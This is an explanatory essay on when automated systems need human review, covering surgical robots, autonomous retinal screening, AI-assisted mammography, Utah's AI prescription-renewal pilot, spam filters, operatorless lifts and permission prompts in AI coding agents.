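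Software might estimate the patient's risks better than a surgeon can, but the decision *whether to operate* also depends on how much the attacks bother her and how much she fears an operation. As with parole, there is no correct answer to use in measuring a machine's error rate. She also has time to think, and half an hour with a doctor is a small burden compared with an operation she might regret. Of the four cases, this is the strongest for requiring a human decision, and the patient is the most important person to involve.

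The surgeon or the machine must then decide *where to cut*. The gallbladder's own duct joins the main bile duct, and cutting the main duct by mistake causes a serious injury. This question does have a correct answer, and a surgeon can often check it in seconds. Suppose the machine picks the wrong duct once in 500 operations, the injury costs $500,000, and a surgeon who checks catches half of these mistakes. Her check prevents about $500 of harm per operation. If she wrongly questions 5% of correct choices, and each false alarm costs $200 in extra time, her false alarms cost about $10 per operation. If her time costs another $10, the check is well worth having. It stays worthwhile unless the machine picks the wrong duct less than about once in 12,500 operations.

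A false alarm from this check delays the operation by only a few minutes. A robot like SRT-H already stops for someone to load a clip, which is a convenient time to ask the surgeon. To reduce automation bias, the surgeon could point to the duct she would cut before she sees the machine's choice.

Although cutting is irreversible, a machine may be better at it than a surgeon once someone has chosen the right place, because precision then matters most. Nobody wants an eye surgeon to approve each pulse of a laser or to guide it by hand. Watching is also a weak safeguard against a sudden slip, because at the rabbit robot's speed limit of 50 millimetres per second, an instrument would travel 25 millimetres in the half-second that a surgeon might need to react.

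Automatic limits can react faster than a person. The robot in the rabbit experiment was set to stop if an instrument strayed more than 5 millimetres from the point where it entered the body, and under the learned system it never strayed more than 0.84 millimetres. All larger deviations that day happened while a person was steering, although the person may have been making harder movements. For cutting, the best arrangement is probably a machine with strict limits and a surgeon who can stop it, although nobody has yet shown that the machine cuts better in gallbladder surgery.

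*Sudden bleeding* is the hardest of the four. If an artery tears, waiting for a person to approve each response could be dangerous, so there would be a strong case for letting a machine act alone if it could find and close the artery in two seconds. For now the surgeon should respond, because the published tests give little reason to think a machine could do this. Bleeding also varies and obscures the camera's view, which makes it harder for a machine to learn from recordings how to respond.

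A future system might immediately press on a bleeding artery, which is easy to undo, and leave the surgeon to decide whether to clip it, open the abdomen or give blood. Until then, a supervising surgeon has to take over in an emergency, perhaps after months of mostly watching. Yang and colleagues suggested that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as hospitals introduced such robots. The evidence on loss of skill is still mixed, but a hospital that relies on surgeons for emergencies would be wise to keep them operating regularly.

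### Consent and liability

Before an operation, a patient agrees to a procedure and its risks, usually assuming that a surgeon will perform it. Many people don't know what surgical robots do now. *Public Perceptions and Determinants of Preference for Robotic-Assisted Surgery* reports a survey of mostly well-educated residents of the United Arab Emirates. Most had heard of robotic surgery, but only a minority understood how the surgeon controls the robot, and only about a third preferred robotic surgery to conventional surgery. Someone who thinks the da Vinci robot already operates by itself can't easily compare it with an autonomous one.

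To give meaningful consent, a patient would need to know which parts of the operation the robot performs, how often it has failed in patients like her, and whether someone who can take over will be in the room. Telling her that the robot is "level 3" would not be enough, since experts don't agree on the levels. She would also need a real alternative, because if the hospital's surgeons no longer do the operation by hand, refusing the robot might mean travelling elsewhere or not having the operation.

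Patients seem to draw the same distinction between movements and decisions as in the gallbladder example. In *Patients’ perceptions of ethical issues in semi-autonomous robot-assisted surgery*, more than half of the participants were willing to have a semi-autonomous operation. They were more willing when the robot had a lot of control over the instruments than when it had more control over surgical decisions. All of them wanted a surgeon in the room. A survey of the general public, *Factors Shaping Public Perceptions of a Range of Robotic Technologies in Surgery*, also found people more open to semi-autonomous robots than to fully autonomous ones, mainly because they worried about safety and reliability. Those worries might fade if the robots prove safe. But almost none of these people had experienced such robots, so their answers are weak evidence of what they would accept from a surgeon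 they trusted.

When a robot injures someone today, the surgeon and the hospital are mainly responsible. Lee and colleagues note that robots at levels 2 and 3 rely on this arrangement, because the surgeon must review what the robot is going to do. They think it may be adequate for current robots but not for more autonomous ones. According to Nordqvist, SAGES, an American society of surgeons, lists clinicians, healthcare systems and AI developers as parties that may be responsible in a 2026 paper on AI liability. SAGES also calls for clearer standards on testing, consent and monitoring.

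It would be fairer to assign responsibility to whoever controlled the decision that went wrong. If a knee robot follows a bad plan that the surgeon properly reviewed and approved, the surgeon should be responsible. The maker should be responsible if the robot departs from the plan and saws too deep, and the hospital should be responsible if it skipped a calibration. Blaming the surgeon for failing to stop a saw within half a second would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed for a failure she had little control over. Patients can't easily find out who was at fault, so a law could require the hospital to compensate them first and then recover the money from the responsible party. This would address much of the responsibility gap without requiring a surgeon to hold the saw.

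The FDA regulates medical devices but not the practice of medicine. Yang and colleagues argue that a robot at level 5, and possibly level 4, would be a device that also practices medicine, so FDA regulation alone would leave a gap. They suggest that the FDA could certify the robot's design while the medical profession licenses the robot, as it does human surgeons.

### If the machine gets better results

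Yang and colleagues asked whether people should trust fully autonomous robots that outperform humans, and left the question open. Peter Kim, one of STAR's developers, thought that if robots improved safety and outcomes, surgery might follow the car industry, where automation began with features such as self-parking.

The main argument for letting a machine operate is that it could injure fewer patients. American surgeons remove about 700,000 gallbladders a year. If they seriously injured five patients in every 1,000 and a machine injured two, requiring a human surgeon would cause 2,100 extra serious injuries a year. A patient might reasonably object to accepting the higher risk in order to have a human operate.

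Defenders of the surgeon's control can answer that measured results may not apply to a particular patient. Trials often exclude the frailest people and those with the most unusual anatomy, and they are too small to rule out rare disasters. Even if all 102 operations in the Indian knee trial went well, the true rate of serious failure could still be as high as 3%. A faulty software update could also injure patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same week, whereas one surgeon's bad habit affects only her own patients.

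These are good reasons to demand large trials, careful monitoring and a surgeon who can take over, but weaker reasons for her to keep doing the cutting once such trials have shown that the machine does it better for patients like hers. Whether her power to take over helps patients also needs testing. Suppose the machine injures two patients in 1,000 and she prevents one of those injuries by stepping in. If she also steps in needlessly in 1% of operations, and 5% of those interruptions injure the patient, she causes about 0.5 injuries per 1,000 operations and still does more good than harm. If she steps in needlessly in 3% of operations, she causes about 1.5 injuries per 1,000, more than she prevents, and patients would be safer if she intervened less.

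The comparison also depends on which surgeon the patient would otherwise have. A robot that is better than the average surgeon may be worse than the best one, and some patients have no surgeon nearby. Participants in the study of patients' perceptions recognised that robots could help these patients, though they wanted a surgeon in the room for their own operations. A robot might be worth using for patients with no surgeon nearby even if it were somewhat worse than a surgeon, but only if someone could deal with an artery that starts to bleed.

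## Medical screening and prescription renewals

A shortage of specialists has already led regulators to let software make some medical decisions alone. Since 2018, American clinics have used a system that reads photographs of diabetic patients' eyes without a clinician looking at the image. In a large Swedish trial of breast screening, AI replaced one of the two radiologists who normally read each scan, unless the scan looked high-risk. In Utah, a company is trying to automate prescription renewals, and began by having a doctor check each one.

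### Eye screening with no clinician reading the image

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that this condition, diabetic retinopathy, affects about a third of people with diabetes, and that systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss. *Determinants for scalable adoption of autonomous AI* notes that medical societies recommend an eye examination every year. Many patients aren't examined every year because there are too few eye specialists, their doctor doesn't refer them, or they don't go.

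IDx-DR, since renamed LumineticsCore, lets a primary care clinic do the screening. A trained staff member photographs the patient's eyes, and the software immediately reports whether they show more than mild retinopathy.

Two numbers describe the accuracy of a test like this. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the test flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without the disease whom it clears. A test that flagged everyone would have 100% sensitivity but 0% specificity, so judging a test requires both numbers.

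The trial behind the American authorisation, reported by Abràmoff and colleagues in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy. Certified photographers also took more detailed images of their eyes, which experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded for comparison. The software had a sensitivity of 87.2%, against a preset target of 85%, and a specificity of 90.7%, against a target of 82.5%. Sensitivity beat its target only narrowly, and its 95% confidence interval, 81.8% to 91.2%, extended below that target. The images were good enough for the software to use in 96.1% of patients. In April 2018 the FDA authorised the software, IDx-DR, the first diagnostic AI in any specialty that could work without a clinician interpreting the image.

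About 24% of the participants had the disease. Among 1,000 patients like them, the software would correctly flag 208, miss 30 and raise 71 false alarms.

Several safeguards make those errors easier to accept. The software only decides whether someone needs to see a specialist. It doesn't choose a treatment, and a clear result doesn't rule out other eye diseases. A specialist diagnoses the patients it flags, so a false alarm means an unnecessary trip and some worry.

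Missed cases are more serious, and nobody reviews them at the time. California's rule for health insurers does the opposite by requiring a person to review refusals, the more harmful kind of output. The 30 patients the software misses depend mainly on next year's screening. If each year's result were independent, the software would miss the same patient two years in a row only about 1.6% of the time. The true figure is probably higher because whatever hid the damage once may hide it again, although retinopathy also tends to get worse and become easier to see. Repeat screening does little for patients whose disease advances quickly or who never come back.

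The maker of IDx-DR also accepts liability by contract, which *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes as innovative but exceptional. An injured patient can therefore hold the company responsible, and the company has a financial reason to look for its own mistakes. This addresses the responsibility gap better than requiring a signature from a clinic doctor who can't read retinal images.

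Software that reads images less accurately than a specialist can still find more disease if it reaches more people. Suppose 100 of a clinic's 1,000 diabetic patients have retinopathy. A specialist would detect 95% of cases, but only half the patients see one, so she finds about 48. Software in the clinic detects 87% and reaches 90% of patients, so it finds 78, but it also makes about 75 unnecessary referrals. The software would find more cases than the specialist as long as it reached at least 55% of patients.

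Later evidence supports the first part of this argument, that more people get screened. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes ACCESS, a randomised trial in which autonomous AI raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed their screening to 100%. It also reports that EyeArt, a competing system, detected 95.7% of the retinopathy that needed referral across 30,405 screening episodes in England. Makers are now trying to reach smaller clinics. *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*, which was funded by the maker, tested a successor to IDx-DR that uses a cheaper handheld camera and takes one picture of each eye instead of two. In *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy*, Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues (2026) evaluated another system in three studies with over 1,200 patients, and staff from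 that system's maker took part.

These studies all measured whether patients got screened or whether the software read their images correctly. Neither measure shows whether screening saved people's sight, which also depends on whether flagged patients reach a specialist and get treated in time.

*Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* points out that removing the clinician also means these systems no longer get regular corrections from the people who used to read the images. If a clinic's camera slowly deteriorated, the software might miss more cases for months before anyone noticed. Having a specialist check a random sample of cleared images would help catch this.

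### Mammograms and the second reader

In many countries' breast screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram independently, then discuss it or get a third opinion if necessary. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most of which show no sign of cancer. Programmes are already short of radiologists, and recent guidelines recommend screening more age groups.

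The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested a way to use fewer readings. It randomly assigned more than 100,000 women in Sweden's public screening programme to ordinary double reading or reading with AI support. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could also use the software's analysis while they read. This was selective review, except that at least one person read every scan.

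Sánchez reports that in an early analysis of the first 80,033 women, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The false-positive rate was 1.5% in both groups. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that in the fuller results, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, while AI support cut their reading workload by 44%. Double reading takes 2,000 readings per 1,000 women, and a 44% cut leaves about 1,120, so the great majority of women in the AI group had a single reader.

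Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have caused harm, so finding more cancers is not necessarily good. Researchers therefore also count *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. If a new method finds more of the dangerous cancers, fewer should turn up between screenings.

In MASAI's final results, the AI group had 12% fewer interval cancers, but a difference that size could easily be due to chance. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, meaning it tested whether the new method was worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. It provides good evidence that dropping most second readings did not cause a large rise in interval cancers, but only weak evidence that it reduced them.

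Even a perfect reader could not prevent most interval cancers. Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, had radiologists re-examine the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 37 of the women (31%), the mammograms showed visible signs that a reader might have missed. If the Swedish cancers were similar, a true 12% reduction would be more than a third of the most that better reading could achieve.

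MASAI didn't test whether AI can replace the first radiologist as well as the second. A radiologist read every mammogram, so the trial can't show what would have happened to the women with low scores if no radiologist had read their scans. The software also both sorted the scans and helped the radiologists read them, and perhaps the help accounted for most of the extra cancers detected.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* gives some idea of what the remaining reader contributes. In this retrospective study of Norwegian mammograms, an older version of an AI model gave the top score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had detected, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. Radiologists had also found the other cancers, which scored 9 or less.

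Suppose a programme screens 10,000 women, finds 50 cancers, and lets software clear the 9,000 or so scans that score below 10. The older version of the software would miss about six of the 50 cancers, and the newer one about three. The last human reader, if kept on these scans, would find roughly one cancer in every 1,400 readings with the older software and one in every 2,800 with the newer. At $20 per reading, that is about $28,000 or $55,000 per cancer, before counting her false alarms. Many health systems would pay that, but the cost per cancer found doubles when the software halves its misses. A programme could also keep a reader for the middle scores and let software clear only the lowest ones.

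The obvious next step would be a trial that assigns women with low scores to one reader or none. It would have to be very large, because a group of 10,000 women with scores below 10 would have only about seven detectable cancers. The single reader might also miss some of those seven. The experiments on automation bias suggest that a radiologist who reads alone and sees a low score could look less carefully. In MASAI, the AI group's higher detection rate suggests that any such effect did not cancel out the benefit of using AI.

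Programmes with enough radiologists can add AI to the two human readings instead of using it to replace one. In the ScreenTrustCAD study, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result, and a scan with a high enough AI score went to a group discussion even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This worked better than ordinary double reading, according to *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, but it does not relieve a shortage of radiologists.

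### Prescription renewals in Utah

American law generally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe drugs, which in effect requires a human. Utah can suspend such rules for companies that want to test an AI product, and in January 2026 it let one, Doctronic, start using AI to renew prescriptions. The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026).

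The agreement lists 192 drugs, including common treatments for high blood pressure, high cholesterol, diabetes, asthma and depression, and also contraceptives, allergy tablets and vitamins. The software may renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days, but it can't start a new drug or change a dose. The agreement excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics, and controlled substances such as opioid painkillers.

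A patient proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle. The software checks a national pharmacy database for a more recent prescription. It then asks what she takes the drug for, whether it is working, and whether she has had side effects, new illnesses or allergies. It also checks her other medicines for dangerous combinations. If her answers fit the clinical guidelines, the renewal goes to her pharmacy for a $4 fee.

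A case goes to a doctor if the database shows a different dose, the information conflicts, the patient may be having complications, or the guidelines don't cover her situation. She can also ask for a doctor at any point, and so can the pharmacist, who sees that the renewal came from an AI system.

The agreement removes human review in three phases:

1. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal before the pharmacy receives it.
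2. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards.
3. From then on, doctors review a sample of 5–10% of renewals each month.

The doctor is in the loop only in phase one. In phase two, she can't stop a bad renewal from going out, though a phone call might reach the patient before they have taken many of the pills.

At the pilot's launch, Fortune (2026) described a review of the first 250 renewals in each category of drug, and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) did the same in November, but the agreement refers to the first 250 patients overall. The difference matters because 250 patients spread over 192 drugs is little more than one per drug, so doctors might approve all 250 without reviewing a patient on a particular blood thinner. Even 250 renewals without a mistake would only show, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below about 1.2%.

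Utah has been slower to relax review than the numbers suggest. The Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), a reply to critics, made the second phase depend on consistent safety in the first. The pilot was still in phase one after seven months, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. It has also been much smaller than Doctronic hoped. The founders had talked of tens of thousands of patients in the first year, but Nonalgorithmic reports 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600.

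### What the Utah results show

Results from the first five months describe how often Doctronic's own doctors agreed with the software. For every 1,000 cases:

| What the software did | Cases | What the reviewing doctors thought |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | The first doctor agreed in about 655 and wanted more information in about 65 |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | The doctor agreed in about 193 and thought the software too cautious in about 87 |

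Doctronic has also publicised a 97% agreement rate, which counts a renewal as appropriate if either of two doctors approved it. The second doctor looked at cases where the first had wanted more information, so her opinion could raise the rate but not lower it. The 91% figure is the better guide to what would happen without review, because it shows that roughly one renewal in 11 would have gone out even though the first doctor wanted more information.

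Some of those disagreements probably reflect differences between doctors. In *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state's medical board, Utah officials reported that the reviewers agreed with the software as often as with each other. Doctronic rated the risk in disputed cases as minor to moderate at most, and the state has started an independent evaluation. Doctronic also reports no adverse events, but it has completed fewer than 600 renewals, so a harm rate as high as one in 200 could have gone unseen so far.

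Agreement is also a poor measure of safety when the doctor sees only what the software has collected. If a patient on a blood thinner forgets to mention her stomach ulcer, the software and the doctor both approve the renewal, and the error counts as a success. In a letter to the state's medical board, the American College of Physicians (2026) similarly argues that agreement rates alone don't establish that the software is safe to use independently. It wants independent, peer-reviewed evidence, including evidence about problems the software misses, before the software renews prescriptions without a doctor's approval.

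The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) went further in April and called for Utah to suspend the pilot immediately. In a letter from 11 members, the board complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It argued that every renewal requires a fresh clinical judgement, since otherwise patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. The American Medical Association likewise told reporters that renewals "aren't routine checkboxes" (Perrone, 2026, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?*). Utah refused to suspend the pilot because a doctor was still reviewing every renewal, which answered the immediate worry but not the objection to later phases.

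A supporter of the pilot at the Cicero Institute, a think tank that promotes such laws, told Perrone that the opposition comes mainly from doctors' economic fears. Doctors and Doctronic both have money at stake, but that doesn't show whether the renewals are safe.

A better reply is that human doctors often use little judgement when they renew prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) notes that clinicians commonly work through a queue of requests for colleagues' patients, with limited attention to recent test results. Most states also let pharmacists give an emergency refill based on dispensing history alone. If the existing review is little more than a formality, the medical board is comparing the software with a standard that many patients don't get.

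The office accepts that this comparison has limits. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. Missing records also matter most in long-term illness, which is what the pilot treats, because kidneys fail and blood pressure changes gradually. The office decided not to require access to a patient's full medical record, partly because an estimated 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. It recommended that Doctronic encourage patients to share their records or have a free video appointment, and ask those who decline for their reasons.

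The memo also proposed stricter rules for riskier drugs. Doctronic would remove flecainide, a drug for irregular heartbeats, from the list. Patients on certain blood thinners would first answer questions about bruising, bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and any "yes" would send the case to a doctor. They would also need up-to-date blood tests and regular appointments. The office had said the list left out drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, so these changes suggest the original list was too broad.

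Liability is less settled than it is for IDx-DR. Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company could not be liable for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed that neither clause should apply to renewals. According to Drug Topics (2026), a Doctronic doctor will still appear as the prescriber in the later phases, even when the software decides alone. The agreement protects that doctor from state discipline for lending her name, but a patient who reads it on the label may well assume that she made the decision. It would be more honest for the label to name the company.

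### Why the three cases differ

Whether a human should have to make a medical decision depends on what an error would do, how soon someone could correct it, and what happens to patients while they wait for a clinician.

| | Eye screening | Mammography | Prescription renewal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most harmful error | Missing retinopathy | Missing a cancer | Renewing a drug that has become dangerous |
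| Reversibility | Usually good if the next test finds it, but lost sight may not return | Worse, because a cancer may spread before the next test | Good for most drugs if someone notices, but a severe bleed can kill |
| Next check | A specialist for flagged patients, next year's screening for the rest | Further tests for flagged women, the next screening or symptoms for the rest | The pharmacist, then the patient's own doctor if she has one |
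| Harm when no clinician is available | Patients go unscreened | Screening is delayed or reaches fewer women | Patients miss doses |

Prescription renewals vary so much that one rule for all of them makes little sense. Suppose software wrongly approves 2% of renewals, and a doctor's review costs $10, catches a third of those mistakes and wrongly delays 5% of the good renewals.

| | Cost of a wrong renewal | Cost of wrongly holding one up | Harm she prevents per case | Harm she causes per case | Gain after her cost |
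|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allergy tablet | $50 | $20 | $0.33 | $0.98 | −$10.65 |
| Blood thinner | $20,000 | $1,000 | $133 | $49 | $74 |

A doctor's review is a waste of money for the allergy tablets but worthwhile for the blood thinner. The result for the blood thinner depends on how much harm a delay does, because a patient who runs out may have a stroke. If wrongly holding up a renewal cost $3,000 instead of $1,000, the doctor would cause slightly more harm than she prevented. Giving the patient a short supply while the doctor checks may solve this. Utah already lets pharmacists dispense up to 30 days of many drugs in an emergency without the prescriber's approval, so the patient could keep taking her pills unless her answers suggested that she was bleeding.

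The timing of the evidence also differs. The FDA reviewed a trial of IDx-DR before any clinic could use the system without a clinician, and MASAI measured the effect of removing a reader against a control group. Utah is gathering evidence while patients use the service. Staged review makes this much safer than an immediate switch to automation, but without a comparison group the pilot can't easily show whether patients do better than they would with an ordinary renewal.

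A shortage of clinicians is a strong reason to delegate to AI only when patients would realistically see no clinician otherwise. The Utah office cites an estimate that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 American deaths a year, but a renewal service can prevent only those caused by difficulty getting a prescription, and some patients go without a drug because they can't afford it. Doctronic also has more than 100 doctors in Utah who see patients by video for $39, so many people who use the $4 service could consult a doctor instead, though less conveniently. A diabetic patient in a town without an eye specialist has no such option, and if the law required a specialist to read her photographs, she might go another year without screening.

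## Low-risk automation

A decision is *low-risk* if its errors do little harm, or if someone can undo them before they do much, however complex the software is. Renewing a prescription for allergy tablets is low-risk because a mistake does little harm and the patient can stop taking the pills. Software that sharpens photographs may be very complex, but a bad result does almost no harm if the program keeps the original. Dinstein and Kim, writing for IAPP, think that people who kept stepping in to correct such software would probably add errors. Cigna described PxDx as simple, but the software's refusals could leave patients with a bill.

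### Spam filters

Gmail blocks nearly 10 million spam emails a minute, or about 14.4 billion a day, according to Google's *Email that keeps your private information safe*. If human reviewers spent five seconds on each, they would need 20 million hours a day, or 2.5 million people working eight-hour shifts. At $15 an hour, this would cost about $110 billion a year. The reviewers would also have to read users' private email.

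The reviewers would find few mistakes. In 2015 Google said that less than 0.05% of wanted mail went to the spam folder, as Van Allen (2015) reported in *Gmail Spam Filter Getting Smarter, Now Blocks 99.9% of Spam*. At that rate, someone who gets 40 wanted emails a day would have about seven a year misfiled. Independent tests also find few errors, but they are too small to confirm a rate that low. In Virus Bulletin's *VBSpam email security comparative review* (2026), filters from Bluepex and Coro each caught about 99.9% of spam without blocking any wanted email. In Virus Bulletin's 2025 review, one filter wrongly blocked four emails and had an error rate of 0.38%, so the test included only about 1,050 wanted emails. A filter that blocked none of them could still be blocking almost 0.3% of wanted mail overall.

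People tolerate these errors because the filter usually moves a suspicious message to a quarantine folder instead of deleting it. If an invoice doesn't arrive, the recipient can search the folder and retrieve it in seconds. Checking the folder only when there is a reason to takes far less work than reviewing every message. But this safeguard works only if the message still exists and the recipient knows to look for it and finds it in time.

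A Florida law firm missed the deadline to appeal a court order that its client pay the other side's legal fees, apparently because the firm's email system had deleted the order as spam, according to ABA Journal's *Law firm's automatic deletion of spam emails is blamed for failure*. The courts refused to give the firm more time. Its former IT consultant testified that he had advised against setting up the system this way, according to the legal blog The Law for Lawyers Today. Logikcull's *Faulty Spam Filter Costs Firm $394,000* puts the cost of fixing the system at $700 to $1,200 a year. The appeal might have failed anyway, but even a one-in-ten chance of overturning the award was worth about $39,000, enough to pay for the fix for more than 30 years.

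People can lose the chance to respond to an email even when the spam filter keeps it. *Lawyer Missed Deadline Due to Spam Folder* (2021) describes a lawyer whose opponent had asked the court to decide the case without a trial. The email telling him about the request went to an obscure spam folder, and he missed the 14-day deadline to respond. An appeals court held that this was no excuse, noting that he had known the date by which such requests were due.

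A spam filter's settings can also change the risk. ABA Journal's *Court Fines Law Firm Over Spam Filter* reports that a firm near Denver made its filter stricter after employees complained about pornographic emails. Nine days later, the firm missed a federal court hearing because the notice had gone to a junk file, and a judge ordered the firm to pay the other side's costs.

A lost medical message could do much more harm. *When Test Results Go Unspoken*, from the malpractice insurer CRICO, describes a heavy smoker whose lung cancer was diagnosed late because nobody told the patient about an abnormal scan. In *Allan Hamilton*, from the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, a British coroner describes a man who emailed his doctor's practice about breathing difficulties and got no reply for three days. He died of pneumonia two days after the reply, and the coroner found that he probably would not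 have died that day if he had seen a doctor when he wrote. A spam filter that hid such a message could have the same result, though neither case involved one.

The sender or recipient usually knows which messages matter, so they can protect those without anyone reviewing the rest. A hospital can phone a patient who hasn't acknowledged a serious result. The North Carolina Bar Association advises lawyers to check their quarantine notices every day, including weekends, and to set the spam filter to always accept email from the court.

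### How lifts lost their operators

Lifts can kill people, so they became low-risk only after engineers built safeguards into them. Elevator World's *The History of Operatorless Elevators*, by the historian Lee Gray, traces the first lifts without operators to the 1890s and 1900s, when manufacturers made them for private houses and small apartment buildings. Gray lists eight steps passengers had to follow, including opening and closing the doors by hand. The car answered only one call at a time and could stop level with the floor only if it moved slowly, so it was adequate for a few families but not for an office tower during the morning rush.

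In the 1920s, engineers at the lift manufacturer Otis developed "collective control", which let a car pick up everyone going the same way. Some buildings employed an operator for the rush hours and let passengers press the buttons the rest of the day. Automatic doors followed in 1948. In *The Evolution of Elevators*, the Otis engineer Nichols dates the first operatorless lift to 1950, in a Dallas office building, although he must mean the modern kind.

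By then, machinery could do most of the operator's work:

| What the operator did | What took it over |
|---|---|
| Kept the car still while the doors were open | Interlocks, which prevent the car from moving until the doors close |
| Stopped level with the floor | Automatic levelling |
| Decided which calls to answer | Collective control, then electronic dispatching |
| Stopped the car in an emergency | A stop button inside the car |
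| Called for help and reassured passengers | An alarm bell, a telephone or loudspeaker link, and recorded messages |

The interlock, which the Las Vegas Review-Journal dates to the 1920s, may have mattered most. *gearless traction elevator*, an account of early electric lifts, attributes 85% of accidents in public lifts to the doors. Careless operators caused some of these by leaving doors unlocked or starting the car while people were still getting in. An interlock prevents these mistakes even when people are careless. Operators had never been much protection against a snapped cable either, and lifts relied instead on the safety brake that Elisha Otis invented in 1852.

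A popular version of this history blames public fear for the long delay. In *Remembering When Driverless Elevators Drew Skepticism*, Henn (2015) told American radio listeners that people hated the automatic lifts of 1900, and that building owners demanded a change only after a strike in 1945. People did fear the lifts. Gray told Henn that they would see no operator in a lift and walk out again. Elevator World's *Talking Elevators* quotes a 1954 New Yorker article that described the public as still "leery" and predicted that owners would keep operators in their new automatic lifts until tenants were "brave enough to do their own button pushing".

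But push-button lifts were common in apartment houses, private homes and small office buildings even before the Second World War, according to *Otis Elevator Company, Inc*. People would hardly have accepted them at home if fear had been the main obstacle. Large offices lacked them because the early machines couldn't handle the traffic. In 1950 an Otis construction supervisor still thought operatorless lifts impractical in busy offices, according to Elevator World's *1950s Innovations in Elevator Cab Design*. He patented a system in which operators would watch the cars on television and run them from the ground floor. Time's *Goods & Services* reported Otis's claim that its new electronic system made self-service practical in such buildings "for the first time", for only 2½% more than lifts with operators.

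The strike began on 24 September 1945, when 15,000 lift operators, doormen, porters and other building workers walked out in New York. Freeman (2021) writes in *Working Class New York* that it kept more than 1.5 million people from work and cost the economy an estimated $100 million. Henn describes the $100 million as lost taxes, but Freeman puts the fall in federal tax collections at $8 million a day. Automatic lifts would not have prevented all the disruption, because a quarter of a million garment workers stayed out to respect the picket lines. On the fifth day, the Timaru Herald's *Lift Workers' Strike* (1945) reported that both sides had accepted arbitration, and the arbitrator later favoured the strikers.

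The strike surely gave owners a reason to want automatic lifts. But Elevator World's *A Tin Hat at the Elevator Historical Society* describes an earlier New York strike that lasted for weeks in 1936, and the city's large offices kept using operators after it. The most likely explanation for the difference is that by 1950 owners could buy automatic lifts that worked in busy buildings.

It also saved them a lot of money. Otis projected that each car would save $7,000 a year in wages. Real Time 1960s' *Elevator Man Headed for Extinction* (1963) reports that the number of operators in New York fell from 35,000 in 1950 to 10,000 in 1963. The Empire State Building planned to spend $2 million on 58 automatic lifts and recover the cost within five years by dismissing 65 operators. Fear probably delayed the change in some offices during the 1950s, but technical limits explain more of the delay in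 the half-century before that.

Some lift passengers in 1963 were afraid of each other rather than the machine. Young women said they waited for a group before getting in, because there was no longer an operator to see what happened. In response, some buildings got cameras in their lifts so the doorman could watch.

### Agents that ask permission

A software agent can ask its user to approve every action, but many users find ways to avoid being asked. Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's prompts. It also reports that by June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had created standing permissions for some commands. Many of these permissions were broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts turned off.

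Mitchell and colleagues explain this "approval fatigue" with a psychological theory that distinguishes fast, habitual thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. People handle routine decisions by habit and don't easily switch to deliberate thinking mid-task. A request to list some files looks much like a request to delete them, and someone who has just approved fifty harmless requests may approve the next one before reading it.

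Anthropic doesn't report what share of an agent's actions are irreversible, but figures from one of its customers, Gusto, suggest that risky actions are uncommon. Anthropic's automated check looks for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. At Gusto, it blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions. If each session has 50 actions and the check blocks only one in each affected session, it blocks one action in 500 overall. This is only a rough guide to the share of irreversible actions, because the check may block some reversible actions and allow some irreversible ones.

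Asking for approval only for payments, deletions and messages to other people would make more sense than asking about every action. Suppose an agent takes 200 actions to prepare a freelancer's monthly accounts. It reads 150 files and writes 45 drafts, then pays one bill, deletes one folder and sends three invoices. Approving all 200 actions at five seconds each would take the freelancer about 17 minutes. If the agent asks about only the last five, she can spend a minute on each and finish in five minutes. Similarly, an engineer profiled in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* lets the agent write code without asking him, but reviews work that affects other teams before it goes out.

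Designers can further shorten the list of actions that need human approval by making more actions reversible. Instead of deleting files, the agent could move them to a bin that keeps them for 30 days, and it could hold each email for ten minutes before sending it. A daily limit on total spending would let the agent make small payments without approval, but not split a $1,000 payment into a hundred payments of $10.

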